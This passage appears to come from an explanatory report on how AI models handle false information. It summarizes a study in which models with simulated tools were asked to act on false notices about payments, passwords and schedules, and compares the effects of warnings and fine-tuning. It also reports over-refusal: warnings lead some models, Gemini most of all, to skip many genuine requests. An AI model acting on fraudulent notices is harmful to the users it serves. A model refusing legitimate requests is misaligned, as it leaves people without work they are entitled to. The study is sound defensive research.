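All these methods change what a model reads in training. Another approach is to make the model more sceptical of what it reads later, and *Beyond Belief*, from October 2026, is a useful test of this. The researchers wrote 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules, and paired each with a genuine one. Five models rated a notice's credibility, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools for doing so. In some runs, the prompt also contained a short advance warning about misinformation.

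| Model | Acted on false notices: no warning | Acted on false notices: warning | Acted on genuine notices: no warning | Acted on genuine notices: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning reduced harmful actions significantly in every model except Qwen. Longer messages that included sample falsehoods and refutations did no better.

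Because false notices are rare, the warning is less successful with Gemini than it first appears. If 100 of every 1,000 notices were false (an invented figure), the warning would stop Gemini from carrying out 22 harmful actions and 369 legitimate ones. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures would be 20 and 63. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on the kind of action involved. A blocked bank transfer is easier to fix than a fraudulent one, but few people would keep an assistant that ignored half of their real appointments.

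Gemini refused every false request for payments or passwords, yet acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 out of 7 on average. It couldn't have checked some of these notices with the information it had. Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when the researchers left out the credibility question, so the results with that question somewhat understate how often the models act on false information.

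Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, then tested them on 204 archived items, about half of them scam text messages and half fact-checked claims. Llama acted on 78% of these items before training and 27% afterwards. Gemma went from 87% to 16%, but the share of genuine requests it acted on also fell, from 98% to 84%. Versions trained only on genuine notices acted on more of the archived items than before, at least 97%, which is a reason to include falsehoods in this kind of training.

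The protection was weaker without the credibility question. The trained Llama acted on 71% of the attacks, and its three training runs differed so much that the improvement over the versions trained only on genuine notices could be chance. The training and the test also used the same tools. This approach is promising for assistants that read untrusted messages, but it doesn't address false beliefs a model may already have from pretraining. The "vaccine" study described earlier, which fine-tuned on false claims paired with corrections, comes closer to addressing them.

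### Looking things up while answering

The simplest remedy for retracted papers may be for a chatbot's software to look up each paper's DOI in Crossref before the chatbot cites it, and to drop the paper or add a warning if it has been retracted. This check would have given the worst-performing research tools in Labenbacher and colleagues' test the information they lacked. It would still miss "stealth" retractions and papers cited without a DOI.

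Research Information's *Why scholarly publishing needs a neutral governance body for the AI age* argues that publishers can't remove a retracted paper from a trained model the way they can remove a PDF from a website. That is broadly true of the model's weights, but the software around the model can check a list of retracted papers that is updated daily.

Claims are harder to look up than papers, because the software has to find a fact-check of the same claim, not just a similar one. When it finds one, the gains are larger than from any remedy applied in training. But the chatbot then depends on fact-checks that its developer may not be helping to pay for.

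### Contracts and disclosure

A licence for AI training could require the publisher to supply a list of retracted papers' DOIs with its archive and update the list regularly, and require the developer to apply the latest list before each training run. In 2024 Informa, which owns the journal publisher Taylor & Francis, gave Microsoft access to nearly 3,000 journals for AI training in a deal worth $10 million. The companies disclosed no mechanism for removing or marking retracted papers.

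Removing retracted papers would shrink publishers' archives very little, since journals have retracted roughly 55,000 of the tens of millions of articles published between 2000 and 2024. Publishers may still object to doing extra work to sell a smaller archive, but they could mark the papers instead of removing them. Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* reports that publishers negotiate these deals without being able to see how AI companies use their content, so a publisher would have trouble telling whether a developer had applied the list.

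EU law gives outsiders a partial view of what models are trained on. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the top 10% of scraped web domains, measured by the amount of content taken. A large newspaper may appear on this list, but a small fact-checking site probably won't, even if a crawler collected every page. The list also doesn't show whether a site's corrections were still attached to the claims when training began.
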